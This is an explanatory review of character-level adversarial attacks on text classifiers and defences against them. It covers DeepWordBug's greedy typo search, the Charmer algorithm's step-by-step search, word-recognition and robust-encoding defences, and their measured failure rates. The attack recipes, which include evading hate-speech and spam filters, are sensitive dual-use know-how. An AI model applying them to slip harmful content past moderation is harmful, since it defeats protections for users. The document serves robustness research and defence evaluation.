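# Defences against character-level attacks on text classifiers, including randomised purification

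## What is a character-level attack, and how is a defence against it measured?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, news services to sort articles by topic, and companies to tell positive reviews from negative ones (sentiment classification). Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. For each text, the network computes a probability for every class, and the program outputs the most probable class.

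A character-level attack changes a few letters, spaces or symbols in a text so that the classifier picks the wrong class, but a person still reads the text as before. The attacker searches for these changes, usually by trying variants on the classifier itself. Spammers, people who post abuse and people who want to pass off machine-written text as their own all have a reason to do this. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a hateful sentence about immigrants that a classifier no longer flagged once two of its words were misspelt. Researchers have tried to stop such attacks by correcting the spelling, cleaning up odd symbols, training classifiers on misspelt text and, in randomised purification, hiding random words and letting a language model fill the gaps before classification.

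### Why a typo matters to a classifier

A neural network computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number on that list. In older classifiers the pieces are whole words, and any word missing from the list, or dictionary, becomes the same entry, "unknown". An attacker can exploit this with typos. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, point out that seven letters allow about 8 billion combinations, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. A random typo therefore almost always produces a word outside the dictionary. If an attacker changes "awful" to "awfxl", the classifier loses strong evidence of a bad review and receives only "unknown" in its place.

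Most of the classifiers in this literature are built on the language model BERT, whose tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits unfamiliar ones into shorter known pieces, so "awfxl" might become "aw", "fx" and "l". The tokenizer discards none of the text, but the network receives a sequence of fragments that rarely or never appeared in its training data, instead of a word whose meaning it had learned.

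The altered text is an adversarial example if it changes the classifier's output while staying close to the original. For character edits, closeness usually means edit distance: the least number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, illustrate it with "Hello", which is one edit away from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" and two away from "Haloo". Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits. In their notation, a classifier *f* is *k*-robust at a text *S* if *f*(*S*′) = *f*(*S*) for every text *S*′ within edit distance *k* of *S*, and any *S*′ in that range with a different output is an adversarial example. (Most authors add that the classifier must have been right about *S* to begin with.)

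Edit distance is only a proxy for whether people can still understand the text as intended. A single edit can change the meaning, as when "not" becomes "now". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the distance does not guarantee a coherent sentence, and they rely instead on psychological research showing that people can easily read text with a few typos.

### The greedy search in DeepWordBug

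Attackers can't try every possible set of typos. With just four misspellings for each word of a 40-word text, each word has five possible forms, including the correct spelling, which makes 5⁴⁰, or roughly 10²⁸, possible texts. Attackers therefore take shortcuts. The most common is a greedy search, which finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and misspells those first.

DeepWordBug, introduced by Gao and colleagues, is the standard example of a character-level attack. Most later studies run it through TextAttack (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a free library that lets researchers run many published attacks in one framework. In the TextAttack version, the attacker first ranks the words by replacing each in turn with an "unknown" marker and measuring how far the classifier's probability for the correct class falls. The attacker then makes four misspelled versions of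 the top word, each with one random typo: a swap of two neighbouring letters, a replaced letter, a deleted letter or an inserted letter. The classifier scores all four, and the attacker keeps the most damaging one. The attack ends if the predicted class has changed; otherwise the attacker moves on to the next word in the ranking. The attacker may not change the same word twice, alter function words such as "the" and "was", or exceed an edit distance of 30.

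Here is an invented run on a one-line restaurant review that a classifier correctly labels negative. The probabilities are invented too.

| Queries | What the attacker sends | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The soup was cold and awful | 0.97 |
| 2–4 | The same text with "soup", "cold" or "awful" replaced by the unknown marker | 0.96, 0.88, 0.58 |
| 5–8 | Four typos in "awful": afwul, awfxl, awul, awfyul | 0.66, **0.60**, 0.63, 0.71 |
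| 9–12 | "awfxl" kept, and four typos in "cold": codl, cokd, cld, coldr | 0.52, 0.49, **0.45**, 0.54 |

After twelve queries, the text reads "The soup was cld and awfxl", at an edit distance of 2 from the original. The classifier now rates it as more likely positive than negative, though a person would still read it as negative.

The original 2018 algorithm by Gao and colleagues was cruder because it ranked the words and then edited them from the top of the list down until it had used up the edit budget, without checking along the way whether the label had already changed. With a budget of 30 edits and their most effective ranking method, they cut the accuracy of a word-based network on news articles from 90.5% to 21.3%. Typos in randomly chosen words only reduced it to 89.3%, so nearly all the damage came from the ranking. But the articles averaged about 41 words, and each edit hit a different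 word, so 30 edits could misspell three quarters of such a text. That is hard to call a small change, though the attack already fooled the network on many texts with a budget of five.

The version of DeepWordBug that stops at the first success makes fewer edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own stronger attack, Charmer, and found that it fooled a BERT news classifier on 60.5% of texts, with an average edit distance just under 12.

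Greedy ranking uses fewer queries than a more thorough search, but it succeeds less often. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search procedures with everything else held fixed, using word substitutions rather than typos. Against BERT on restaurant and business reviews, with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, the ranked search succeeded on 55.3% of texts and used 232 queries on average. A greedy search that reconsidered every word at every step succeeded on 63.2% but needed 1,480 queries. If character edits behave similarly, a classifier that withstands DeepWordBug may still be fooled by a more thorough search over the same typos.

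### What the attacker gets to observe

The loop above is a score-based attack, meaning that it needs the classifier's probabilities. In a hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the predicted class, so the ranking step fails. Hiding "awful" moves the probability from 0.97 to 0.58, but the label stays "negative" whichever word is hidden, so every word looks equally unimportant. Whether a defended system returns probabilities or only a label can therefore change a test's result substantially.

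An attacker who cannot see the classifier's scores can still search for an attack on a substitute. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes one method, in which the attacker collects the victim's labels on a set of other texts, trains a substitute classifier on them, and crafts the attack there. It reports that this remains effective when the attacker has only labels. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) treats the local copy as practically the only realistic route, because a website would easily notice hundreds or thousands of queries that differ by a word. That seems right for a large platform that watches its traffic. It is less clear for a spam filter that anyone can download, because the attacker can then query the actual filter at home without being noticed.

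### Accuracy, before and after

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, set out the measures that most studies of defences use. Take 1,000 test texts. The classifier labels 950 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%. The attacker then works on those 950 (there is no point in attacking a text that the classifier already gets wrong), and 380 of them survive. Accuracy under attack is 380 out of 1,000, or 38%. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct texts that the attacker turned into errors:

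(950 − 380) / 950 = 570 / 950 = 60%.

The attack success rate can make some defences look better than they are. Suppose a defended classifier labels 800 of the 1,000 texts correctly before the attack and 400 after it. The defence has lowered the success rate from 60% to 50%, but only 20 more texts are classified correctly under attack, while 150 more are misclassified when there is no attack. Reporting clean accuracy alongside accuracy under attack shows this trade-off.

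Studies also define these measures differently. The toolkit OpenAttack divides the successes by all the texts it attacked, so if a tester feeds in all 1,000, the 570 successes give a success rate of 57% instead of 60%. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports "adversarial accuracy", defined as 100 minus the success rate. For the 60% above, adversarial accuracy is 40%, while accuracy under attack is 38%. These differences are small when clean accuracy is high and grow as it falls.

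The attacker's budget matters more than any of this. Li and colleagues allowed at most 50 queries per word of text, or about 2,200 for an average news item, and let the attacker change at most 30% of the words in news items and 10% in long film reviews. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* set no limit on queries and noted that the field had no established protocol. A lower cap raises accuracy under attack even when the defence is no better. The TextAttack documentation warns against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because each has its own constraints and an attack can look better only because its constraints are looser. Many studies also report the average number of queries the attacker needed, as a rough measure of how much work a defence adds.

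### Replayed texts and fresh attacks

A tester can attack a defended classifier in two ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the defence. The first is to attack an undefended classifier once, store the adversarial texts, and replay them against every defence. The second is to run the whole search again on each defended classifier, so that the ranking and the choice of edits depend on that classifier's outputs.

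Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed how misleading replay can be. They trained a BERT sentiment classifier, attacked it with TextFooler (a word-substitution attack), and stored the results. They then retrained the same model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which is not a defence.

| BERT on film reviews (IMDB) | Clean accuracy | Replayed texts | Fresh attack |
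|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Retrained, new seed | 96.7% | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| Retrained, another seed | 97.1% | 76.2% | 2.5% |

A new seed appears to be a very effective defence when tested on replayed texts, but it gives no protection against a fresh attack. Si and colleagues conclude that the stored texts exploit quirks specific to the model they came from. They found that ordinary training on adversarial texts also looked good on replay and poor under fresh attack.

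This is somewhat at odds with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose DeepWordBug texts, made against one network, cut the accuracy of others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. The stopping rule probably explains the difference. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves a text barely on the wrong side of one model's boundary, whereas the original DeepWordBug kept adding typos until it had used all 30 edits. The models also differed, so this is a guess. Either way, testing on replayed texts can expose a weak defence but gives little evidence that a defence is strong.

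An adaptive attack is a harder test than a fresh run of an existing attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a critique of defences for image classifiers, calls an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is fully specified and uses knowledge of how the defence works. Running DeepWordBug afresh lets its search respond to the defended classifier's scores, but the search procedure is not adapted to the defence.

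### The usual test sets

Three English datasets recur in this literature. AG News contains short news items in four topics, with 7,600 test texts of about 40 words each. IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, which average 208 words by Li and colleagues' count, with 25,000 in the test set. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, also labelled positive or negative and typically around 20 words long, with 1,821 in the test set.

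A long review gives the attacker more words to corrupt, but it also contains more evidence that the attacker has to overcome, and every extra word adds queries. Attacking long texts is so slow that testers often use only a sample. Si and colleagues attacked 488 IMDB reviews. In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) ran DeepWordBug against their version of randomised purification on 1,000 AG News texts but only 100 IMDB reviews, because of the computing time. For an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way with 100 texts and about three with 1,000.

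## How do character edits differ from word substitutions?

A word substitution replaces a whole word, usually with a synonym. If an attacker changes "awful" to "terrible", the new word is in the tokenizer's vocabulary and appeared many times in the network's training data. The attacker relies on the network giving each synonym slightly less weight than the original word, so that enough replacements change the predicted class. A typo acts earlier, by changing how the tokenizer splits the text.

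### What the tokenizer makes of a typo

BERT's tokenizer splits a word that is not in its vocabulary by cutting off the longest piece at the start of the word that the vocabulary contains, then repeating this on the rest. The examples below are real tokenizer output from, in order, *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022), *Noisy Text Data* (2020) and *Adv-BERT* (2020).

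| Intended word | With a typo | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| boston | bosfon | bo, sf, on |
| nature | natuee | nat, ue, e |
| robustness | robustnesss | robust, ness, s |

The tokenizer keeps "boston" whole but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on", none of which suggests a city. The typo in the last row is probably milder, because it comes at the end of the word and the tokenizer still produces the token "robust".

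One typo can be enough to mislead a classifier on a short text if the attacker chooses the right word. *Adv-BERT* reports that BERT's accuracy on single sentences from film reviews fell from 92.9% to 69.0% when each sentence had one typo in the word to which the model was most sensitive. Accuracy fell only to 86.1% when the typo was in a random word, and to 91.7% when it was in the word to which the model was least sensitive.

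The number of fragments seems to matter too. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tried many kinds of character edit on a classifier built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. They report that the classifier lost more correct answers as the edits increased the number of tokens. With an invisible space after every character, one version of the classifier lost 72% of its correct answers. Their texts were synthetic and all the versions shared one underlying model, so the pattern may not hold for other texts or models.

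*RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes character-level attacks as often aiming to create unknown tokens. That fits older classifiers with whole-word dictionaries but is mostly wrong for BERT. Abad Rocamora and colleagues counted how many attacked texts contained at least one unknown token. They found none for DeepWordBug on any of their five datasets. For TextBugger, which deliberately tries to create unknown tokens, the share was 17% to 50%, depending on the dataset. Ordinary typos therefore work against BERT mainly by breaking words into fragments.

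Large language models also split misspelt words. In an example from *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is a single token, but without its "p" it becomes "de", "vel" and "oment". *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) cites earlier evidence of internal mechanisms that recover the original token from differently split pieces, so these models may partly repair the damage. Charmer still fooled the 2023 model Llama 2 on most texts (figures below), so any such repair is far from complete, at least in that model.

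### Does the text still mean the same?

*destroR* (2025) names TextFooler and BAE as standard baselines for word substitution. TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues published in 2020, ranks words by their importance to the classifier, much as DeepWordBug does, and then tries synonyms for the top-ranked words. Each new word must be close to the old one in an embedding, a numerical representation that places related words near each other, and a second model must rate the whole sentence as similar to the original. BAE uses a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, to find replacements that fit the context.

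A substituted word can fit the context and still change the meaning. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) quotes a film review in which passion, melodrama, sorrow, laughter and tears "cascade over the screen effortlessly". The BAE attack changed melodrama to shame, sorrow to humour, tears to greed and "the screen" to "the pages". The edited review is grammatical but no longer describes the same film.

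TextGrad is a word-substitution attack that uses the classifier's gradients to choose replacements. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a finding that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. *TextGrad* (2022) counts an attacked text as valid if a human annotator, choosing between positive and negative, gives it the same label as the original. If the 56.5% comes from that test, the annotators chose the opposite label more often than they would have by guessing at random.

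That figure is for one attack, and word substitution in general does better. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people the output of nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. The participants mislabelled 28.1% of the attacked texts and 11.2% of the unaltered ones. The error rate was 44.6% for BAE, which is close to guessing, and 14.1% for TextFooler, which is not significantly different from the rate for unaltered texts. TextFooler therefore mostly preserves the label, although participants suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of its texts.

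Character edits should preserve meaning better than word substitutions, because a reader can usually recover the intended word, but the evidence from human studies is limited. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level attacks out of their study because people notice them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues dispute the claim about spelling checkers, having broken two defences of that kind. Readers can also notice a typo and still understand the word, as with "awfxl" for "awful". Typos are common in honest writing, so an odd spelling may raise less suspicion than an odd synonym, but Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test this.

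Fluency scores are a poor substitute for human readers here. A popular one is perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues computed it with the language model GPT-2 for three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

Judged by perplexity, the sentence with the opposite meaning is a much better adversarial example than the one with a harmless double letter. A tester who filters attacks by perplexity will therefore favour word substitutions, including those that change the meaning. The same researchers instead measured similarity with a sentence encoder, which suits the job better but can't fully replace a human reader.

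### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers usually limit word-substitution attacks by the share of words changed, and character-level attacks by edit distance in characters. The two measures can rank the same pair of edits differently. Changing "awful" to "awfxl" and changing "awful" to "terrible" each alter one word, but the typo takes one character edit and the synonym takes seven.

Counting words also runs into trouble when the attacker inserts or deletes a space. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, use a typical formula for the size of a word substitution. For an original text of *n* words, it compares the two texts position by position and divides the number of mismatches by *n*. This works as long as every replacement is a single word. Now take "it's a charming and often affecting journey", based on a sentence in SST-2, and replace the first "a" in "charming" with a space:

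it's / a / **ch** / **rming** / **and** / **often** / **affecting** / journey

The text has grown from seven words to eight, and every word after the break has moved along by one place. Five of the original seven positions no longer match, although the attacker changed only one character. The Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ) is undefined for this pair. Deleting a space turns "often affecting" into "oftenaffecting" and moves every later word back by one place. A defence that assumes an attacker alters a few words and leaves the others in place is therefore not designed for attacks that insert or delete spaces.

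### How many texts are one edit away?

An attacker can choose from far more typos than synonyms. *TextGrad* ran TextFooler with 50 candidates per word. At that setting, "The soup was cold and awful" has at most 300 versions with one word replaced (6 words × 50 candidates), and fewer in practice because words like "the" have no useful synonyms.

For character edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues derive an upper limit. A text of *n* characters offers 2*n* + 1 places for an edit: the *n* characters themselves, plus *n* + 1 gaps before, between and after them. In each place the attacker can put any character of the alphabet, or nothing. Putting a new character over an old one is a replacement, putting nothing there is a deletion, and putting a character into a gap is an insertion. With an alphabet of *A* characters, the number of texts within one edit is therefore at most

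(*A* + 1) × (2*n* + 1).

The soup sentence has 27 characters, counting spaces, and so 55 places. The AG News test texts use 82 different characters, including capitals and punctuation, so the limit is 83 × 55 = 4,565. This is slightly too high because some choices leave the text unchanged and others produce the same text twice (adding an "o" before or after the one in "soup" gives the same result). Excluding these cases leaves 4,483 altered texts, about fifteen times the number of single-word substitutions.

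The number of possible edited texts grows quickly with the length of the text and much faster with the number of edits. For the longest AG News text tested, which has 844 characters, the upper limit is 140,187 with one edit. For the short soup sentence, the limit is about 22 million with two edits.

### How Charmer searches the set

Charmer, the attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, avoids most of this work by first finding out where an edit would hurt. It is a score-based attack and proceeds in rounds:

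1. Put a space in each of the 2*n* + 1 places in turn, and delete the character instead where there is already a space. After each trial, record how far the best-scoring wrong class is ahead of the correct one, or how close it has come.
2. Keep the 20 places where the trial did the most damage.
3. In each of those 20 places, try every character of the alphabet, and also try deletion.
4. Keep the single most damaging edit. Stop if the classifier now gives the wrong class. Otherwise begin again at step 1 with the edited text.

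The attacker stops after 10 edits, or after 20 on AG News, where the texts are longer. The alphabet contains only characters that occur in the test set, which excludes most exotic symbols but not all. One of the five test sets, QNLI, contains rare characters that BERT's tokenizer turns into the unknown token, and about 11% of Charmer's texts there contained that token.

For the soup sentence, one round takes 55 trials with a space and 20 × 83 = 1,660 with other characters, for a total of 1,715 instead of 4,565. The saving is much larger on long texts. The 844-character news item needs 3,349 trials per round instead of 140,187. On SST-2, trying more than 20 places kept raising the success rate, but too slowly to justify the extra time. Picking the places at random worked far worse.

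DeepWordBug ranks the words once and then tries four random typos in each. Charmer ranks individual character positions, updates the ranking after every edit, and tries every character in the top-ranked positions. It can also edit the same word twice or split a word in two. On the five datasets, it most often inserted punctuation, such as brackets, full stops, commas and dollar signs, which few people would call typos.

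### Results on undefended classifiers

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the attacks on undefended, publicly available BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from AG News and 872 from SST-2. The edit counts are averages, measured in characters.

| Attack | Kind of change | AG News: success rate | AG News: edits | SST-2: success rate | SST-2: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | characters | 98.5% | 3.7 | 100% | 1.5 |
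| DeepWordBug | characters | 60.5% | 11.8 | 81.4% | 3.7 |
| TextFooler | words | 79.0% | 53.2 | 95.2% | 17.2 |
| TextGrad | words | 85.9% | 55.4 | 94.0% | 21.6 |

On AG News, Charmer changed the predicted topic of nearly every item, with fewer than four character edits on average. DeepWordBug had failed on about 40% of the texts that the classifier initially got right, but Charmer found an adversarial example for almost all of them within its limit of 20 edits. As with word substitutions, a more thorough search finds adversarial examples that a quick one misses.

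The comparison with TextFooler is harder to interpret. Counting character edits puts TextFooler at a disadvantage because it replaces whole words. Replacing "awful" with "terrible" takes seven edits, and at that rate 53 edits amount to about eight words. TextFooler's substitutions must also pass similarity checks, while Charmer can make a word unrecognisable as long as it stays within its edit limit. Charmer's looser rules therefore explain part of the difference in success.

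A single character edit seems to fool classifiers more often than a single word substitution. Charmer, allowed one edit, fooled a BERT classifier trained for SST-2 on 64.0% of texts. *TextGrad* reports that TextFooler, allowed to change 5% of the words (about one word in a typical SST-2 sentence), succeeded on 14.6% of texts against another BERT classifier trained for the same task.

Charmer succeeds often but uses many queries. A round on AG News takes at least 1,660, so Charmer would not finish its second round under the limit that Li and colleagues set in their tests of defences, which was about 2,200 queries for an average news item. A faster version, which keeps one place instead of 20, still fooled BERT on 95.9% of AG News texts with 4.9 edits on average.

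Charmer also works against larger models. Its faster version succeeded on 95.5% of SST-2 texts against Llama 2-Chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with an average of 2.6 edits. TextFooler succeeded on 85.8% and DeepWordBug on 50.8%. However, Charmer's texts transfer no better to other models than TextFooler's. Both attacks succeeded much less often when the researchers tested the same texts on a different model.

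These results are from 2024, and no attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to have improved on them for the same classifiers. The closest successor, from *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), was designed to be fast enough to use during training. It tries 50 random positions in a text, then 50 random characters at the most damaging position. It processed a batch of 128 texts in about 3 seconds, compared with 118 for Charmer, but the researchers did not present it as stronger and still used Charmer for their tests. Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several word-substitution attacks in sequence, so that later attacks could catch texts that earlier ones had missed.

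### Why a list of synonyms does not stop a typo

One defence against word substitution is to list the synonyms an attacker might use for each word and make the classifier give the same answer for all of them. The list for "awful" might contain "terrible" and "dreadful" but would not contain "awfxl", so the defence does not guarantee the same answer for the typo.

Adding misspellings to the list is not a practical fix. "Charming" has 434 one-edit variants using only lower-case letters, and more with punctuation marks, which are the edits Charmer makes most often. Allowing a second edit multiplies the number. Some variants would also be real words with different meanings, such as "gold" and "bold" for "cold". An attacker can also split the word, as in "ch rming", which leaves no single word to look up.

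Training on word substitutions does not protect a classifier against character edits either. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that training on TextGrad's output cut TextFooler's success on SST-2 from 95.2% to 71.4%, but single character edits still succeeded on 67.3% of texts, compared with 64.0% before. A good result against TextFooler is therefore no evidence that a defence can withstand DeepWordBug or Charmer. Defences against character edits can also fail against word substitutions. A spelling corrector, for example, would leave "terrible" unchanged because it is spelled correctly.

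## Can a spelling corrector or a coarser word code stop the attack?

A typo harms a classifier by breaking a familiar word into fragments, so one defence is to repair the word before it reaches the classifier. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a network to guess the intended word behind each misspelling. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, instead gave each word and its likely typos one shared code and trained the classifier on the codes. Both defences did well in their designers' tests, but failed badly in 2024 when Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested them with looser constraints on the attack.

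### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

For each word, the recogniser receives the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between, without their order. For "awful" these are an "a", an "l", and one each of "f", "u" and "w". The misspelling "afwul" produces the same description, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change the input. The design is based on psychological research which found that people can read words with jumbled letters as long as the first and last letters stay in place.

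A recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries information along, then reads these descriptions in both directions. At each position it outputs the most likely word from a list of 10,000, using the neighbouring words to help settle doubtful cases. Pruthi and colleagues added random typos to film reviews from the collection behind SST-2 and trained the network to output the original words.

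For a word outside its list, the network outputs "unknown". This happens often enough to matter, since 5.25% of the words in the test reviews never occurred in the training reviews. Pruthi and colleagues compared three fallbacks:

- Pass the word on to the classifier as the attacker wrote it.
- Replace it with the neutral word "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- Hand it to a second recogniser, trained on a larger set of film reviews, with a list of about 78,000 words.

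The attacker tries every permitted typo on the defended classifier until the label changes. If two typos are allowed, it keeps the most damaging single typo and tries every possible second typo alongside it. It may edit only the inside of words that have at least four letters and are not function words.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on single sentences from film reviews. The wrong-words column comes from a separate test with a random typo in every longer word. Sensitivity is explained below.

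| Defence | Wrong words | Sensitivity | No attack | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Spelling checker (After the Deadline) | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, passing unknown words on | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, with a second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, with the neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | **75.0%** | **68.0%** |

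One well-chosen typo halved BERT's accuracy. The neutral-word version brought it back to 75.0% but lowered clean accuracy by two points. When the attacker could only swap inner letters, this version's accuracy stayed at 88.3% with one or two swaps, as expected from its design. A single inserted letter did more harm, cutting accuracy to 78.0%.

### Why the most accurate recogniser was not the most robust

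The version with a second recogniser got far fewer words wrong than the neutral-word version, but BERT did slightly worse with it under attack. The gap is only two points with one typo and half a point with two typos, but all four kinds of classifier that Pruthi and colleagues tested did worse under attack with the second recogniser.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker tries ten typos of "awful". Recogniser A restores seven and turns the other three into "useful", "lawful" and "artful". Recogniser B restores only six and replaces the other four with "a". Recogniser A makes fewer mistakes, but the attacker can choose among three wrong words, and "useful" makes a bad review look better. With recogniser B, the attacker can only remove the word.

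Pruthi and colleagues define sensitivity as the number of different outputs divided by the number of typos tried. In the example, recogniser A produced four different words from ten typos, so its sensitivity is 40%, while recogniser B's is 20%. In their measurements with BERT, sensitivity was highest when the recogniser passed unknown words on, because every misspelling then reached BERT as a new string of fragments. They conclude that sensitivity mattered more than the error rate, at least among recognisers whose error rates were already fairly low.

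Replacing unknown words with the neutral word "a" can lower accuracy when names matter, because it also replaces correctly spelt names. On 200 pairs of sentences, where BERT had to decide whether both meant the same, this cut clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%. Passing unknown words on unchanged did not reduce clean accuracy. After two typos, accuracy was 81.5% with this method, 82.5% with the neutral word and 31.0% with no defence.

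### One code for a word and its typos

Jones and colleagues considered an attacker who can put one typo in every word, instead of one or two in the whole sentence. Even "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 possible versions. They could not test every version against the recogniser, so they used a search that kept only the five most damaging versions at each step. On SST-2, this search still cut the accuracy of BERT with the neutral-word recogniser from 89.6% to 53.2%.

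Their own defence sorts 100,000 common English words into clusters. The words in a cluster share one code, which is the most frequent word among them. A typo gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. For example, "aet" could be a typo of "at" or of the rare word "abet", so it gets the code for "at". A string that is not a typo of any of the 100,000 words becomes the marker that BERT uses for a hidden word. BERT then trains on texts with codes in place of words.

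It is hard to decide which words should share a code. Ideally, a word and all its typos would have the same one, a property that Jones and colleagues call stability. The surest way to achieve this is to put any two words with a common typo in the same cluster, but that can also join words that have no typo in common. "At" and "abet" share the typo "aet", and "abet" and "about" share "abot", so all three words get the same code and the classifier can no longer tell "at" from "about". This reduces fidelity, which is how well the codes keep different texts apart.

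Jones and colleagues therefore used a program that balances the two. It begins with every word in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger most improves a weighted sum of stability and fidelity. It stops when no merger helps. The stability score falls as the typos of a word lead to more different codes, and frequent words count for more. The fidelity score falls when frequent words share a code. If two words make up shares *p* and *q* of ordinary text, their formula puts the loss from merging them at

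2*pq* / (*p* + *q*).

Suppose "at" has a share of 0.5%, "about" 0.3% and "abet" 0.0001%. The penalty for merging "at" with "abet" is then 0.000002, while the penalty for merging "at" with "about" is 0.00375, almost 1,900 times as much. A rare word can therefore be merged with a common one for almost no penalty. The classifier will treat "abet" as "at", but "abet" will seldom appear.

The codes also make it possible to check every typo the attacker could use. Suppose that in "The soup was cold and awful", typos of "cold" can produce two codes (inserting one letter gives "could"), and every other word always keeps its own code. The attacker can misspell the sentence in a huge number of ways, but the classifier can receive only two coded versions. If it labels both as negative, no attack within the rules can succeed. On SST-2, 66% of the sentences had just one possible coded version.

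The next table compares the systems on SST-2 and on average over six tasks, including paraphrase detection and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "Codes, stability only" groups all words that share a typo, and "codes, balanced" uses the weighted sum.

| System | SST-2, no attack | SST-2, attacked | Six tasks, no attack | Six tasks, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 8.7% | 86.2% | 6.6% |
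| BERT with recogniser | 89.6% | 53.2% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with codes, stability only | 80.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with codes, balanced | 83.1% | **80.7%** | 76.1% | **71.3%** |

The codes' figures under attack cover every permitted combination of typos. The figures for BERT alone and for the recogniser come from the limited search, so a better search could lower them. The comparison therefore understates the codes' advantage under these rules.

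With this defence, clean accuracy fell by about ten points on average, ranging from about 4 points on one of the paraphrase tasks to more than 15 on MNLI, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. By the SST-2 figures, the balanced codes produce fewer errors overall than undefended BERT only if attackers write more than about 13% of the texts. A spam filter may well face that share, though most sentiment classifiers probably do not.

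Part of this loss comes from coding each word separately. The recogniser uses the surrounding words, which helps it detect whether "could" is a typo for "cold". But using context this way means a typo in one word can change the output for its neighbours, and checking every combination is no longer feasible. Jones and colleagues leave codes that use context to future work.

Codes can be finer if the attacker may only shuffle the inner letters of words. The first letter, the last letter and the sorted inner letters then identify each word's cluster, because shuffling doesn't change them. Average accuracy with such codes was 81.4% with or without an attack, while a limited search over the same shuffles cut undefended BERT's accuracy to 15.7%.

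### Charmer with and without the limits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues suspected that both defences owed their success to restrictions on the attacker. They identified five:

1. The attacker may not edit the same word twice.
2. The first letter of each word must stay as it is.
3. So must the last letter.
4. Words of fewer than four characters are off limits.
5. The attacker may only use lowercase English letters.

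They then ran their Charmer search on SST-2, again with at most ten edits per sentence, against BERT behind the recogniser and a BERT trained on the balanced codes. For each middle row below, they lifted one limit and kept the other four.

| What Charmer may do | Success rate against the recogniser | Success rate against the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Obey all five limits | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Edit the same word again | 74.1% | 5.5% |
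| Edit short words | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Edit last letters | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Edit first letters | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Use other characters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Ignore all five limits | 100% | 100% |

The limits alone give almost no protection. With all five limits in place, Charmer still succeeded on 96.7% of sentences against undefended BERT. After accounting for clean accuracy, about 3% of all sentences were still classified correctly with no defence, 26% with the recogniser and 83% with the codes.

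The recogniser's 26% is much lower than the 68.0% that Pruthi and colleagues measured with two typos, although Charmer needed only about two edits on average when it succeeded. Charmer could make up to ten edits on difficult sentences and replace a letter with any other, while Pruthi and colleagues' attacker could only use neighbouring keys. So the recogniser was already weak against a more thorough search before anyone lifted a limit.

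The codes remained effective under all five limits because their protection does not depend on how well the attacker searches. Allowing edits to short words made no difference, which fits the original guarantee because Jones and colleagues had already let their attacker turn "was" into "wis". The guarantee does not cover a second edit to the same word, but allowing one raised the attack's success rate only to 5.5%.

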